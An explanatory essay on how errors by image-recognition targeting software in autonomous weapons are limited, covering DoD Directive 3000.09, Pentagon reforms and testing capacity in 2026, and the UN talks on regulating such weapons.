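Armed forces can reduce the harm from a brittle detector without improving it, by restricting the weapon that uses it to a smaller area or a shorter mission. If the weapon encounters $n$ civilian objects and wrongly attacks a share $f$ of them, the expected number of wrong attacks is $n \times f$. These restrictions reduce $n$, while testing and retraining reduce $f$.

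In the earlier example of trucks on a road, the narrower model wrongly flagged nine of the 900 civilian vehicles that passed in a day. A drone that attacked every flagged vehicle would therefore make nine wrong attacks a day. If the commander allowed attacks only during two hours at night, when 20 civilian vehicles pass, the expected number would fall to 0.2. This assumes that the model works as well at night as by day, which the commander would have to test.

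Limiting the types of target that software may attack can also help, because fewer civilian objects look like tanks than like military trucks. But an enemy can move supplies outside the permitted hours or in vehicles that are not on the list. These limits also don't prevent errors caused by a wrong record of a fixed building. The school in Minab, for example, was where the planners expected the target to be.

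### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these questions is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

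The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specific the operator's choice of target is. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. An operator who chose one truck on a screen would be using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sent a drone to attack any truck on a stretch of road would be using an autonomous weapon.

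For both kinds, the directive requires realistic testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It also contains several of the measures described above:

- The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.
- Tests of weapons that use AI must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, as they would need to after a change of camouflage.
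- After the initial operational tests, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.
- Somebody must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Moving a recognition system from a ground vehicle to a drone could easily require a new review if the original weapon was autonomous.

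These rules would catch many kinds of brittleness if the military applied them strictly, but the directive does not mention viewing angle or set a maximum error rate. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon could therefore pass realistic tests that included few overhead views if the people writing the test plan did not think to include more.

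Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing. These are semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. A missile-defence battery such as the Patriot could fall into the second group. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so it probably does not apply to a planning tool such as Maven.

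The directive requires that the design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force, but not that a person approve each attack. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out, this phrase has lacked a clear definition. An operator might exercise judgement by choosing a particular truck, or by choosing an area where a drone may search for trucks to attack. In the second case, the operator has no chance to notice that the software has mislabelled a school bus as a truck.

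### Pressure to field weapons faster

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list published under the Pentagon's new secondary name, the Department of War, still showed the January 2023 version, unchanged. The requirements described here come from that version, and a later update may change them.

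A week after the president's order, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might cause such incidents by manipulating hastily introduced weapons. The order also addresses safety. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, one of its four pillars is that AI systems be reliable, robust and controllable, and it calls for a plan that includes a test range for national-security AI.

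NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, because the relevant chapter of the doctrine is about the future and the official described current practice. But monitoring would be a weaker safeguard than approval, because a monitor has to notice an error and intervene in time, whereas an attack that needs approval does not go ahead if the person does nothing.

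Counter-drone weapons have their own, faster safety review process. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. Officials may also grant temporary approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

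This is reasonable when two services would otherwise repeat identical tests while drones attack their troops. However, deciding what counts as a material change for a neural network is difficult, because retraining can add errors even if the weapon looks the same. A quick comparison of both versions on a fixed set of images would help reveal those errors without a full review.

### Who would do the testing

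The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to enforce much of this. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law and have the office ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. With more duties and less money, the office would probably run fewer tests or rely more on tests run by the developers.

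Evidence from inside the programmes is limited but not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
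| Officials who said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use | 3 of 10 |
| Authorised posts filled in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division, as of February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Identifying risks is part of good testing, so the first figure is not a sign of failure. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten answers cannot represent 300 projects. The third figure is the most worrying for brittle software, because a detector can pass its tests and then fail when the enemy, the season or the camera changes, and without monitoring nobody may notice.

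DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a "red team", a group of specialists who attack military AI systems as an enemy would and report how the systems fail. Like the Marines, the team could expose weaknesses that ordinary test plans overlook. But a red team mainly tests deliberate attacks, such as tampered training data or patterns that mislead a camera, so systematic tests of ordinary vehicles at ordinary angles would still be needed.

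MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October from the leaders of Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon programme, saying that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which weapon systems expand. Combat is a realistic test, but it gives a biased record of errors. Hits are recorded on video, but a drone that flies past a disguised truck may leave no sign that it missed anything. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, the army may never learn who was inside. Exercises are better for measuring misses and false alarms because the testers know where every vehicle is.

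### The text agreed in September 2026

International talks have focused on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group did not decide whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

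The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so "weakened" is its judgement, but the changes it lists are specific:

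- The final text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons.
- It covers only international humanitarian law, the law that applies in armed conflict, instead of all international law.
- It no longer mentions ethical considerations.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The first and last changes matter most for image recognition. Developers choose the training images and test angles long before anyone uses the weapon. A detector that works from the side but fails from above is unreliable in the way the deleted words cover. The remaining text could still apply to a weapon with such a detector if the weapon could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, but states would have less explicit guidance on what they had to test beforehand.

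### What the November conference decided

The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and reached agreement early on the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposal failed.

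The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By September, a majority of 70 members supported negotiating a binding instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments.

In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. States could try to write a treaty outside the convention, where a single objection would not stop them. That might produce stronger rules sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

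### National testing or binding limits

The United States relies largely on its own testing and review. The best argument for this approach is that national testers can examine the actual weapon, including secret software and data that no government would show to a rival. They can also change the tests as the technology changes, while a treaty might take years to amend. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Supporters can add that a country that accepts strict limits may face an enemy that does not. The Pentagon's new doctrine similarly says that adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

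Campaigners reply that a government can weaken its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. The order to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and the provision for waivers both support this concern. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. National testing also does little for people in countries whose armies test badly or not at all.

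The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. It contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path a soldier can predict. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

A ban on targeting people would avoid some of the hardest recognition problems, such as telling a wounded soldier from one who can still fight. It would not prevent an attack on a civilian truck that software had mistaken for a military one, so the restrictions on other weapons would matter too. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover that case only if states agreed how to measure predictability. Because every image classifier makes some errors, a treaty would need something like a required range of test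 angles or a maximum rate of false targets to separate acceptable weapons from banned ones.

Opponents of binding rules can fairly object that such limits would be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether its software recognises a bus from above, and its owner could install a different model the next day. Limits on area and duration are somewhat easier to check, because a weapon can record where it flew, what it detected and why it attacked. The Senate bill would require American weapons to keep such records. A treaty could require the same of every member, though investigators would still depend on the state that fired the weapon to hand over the records.
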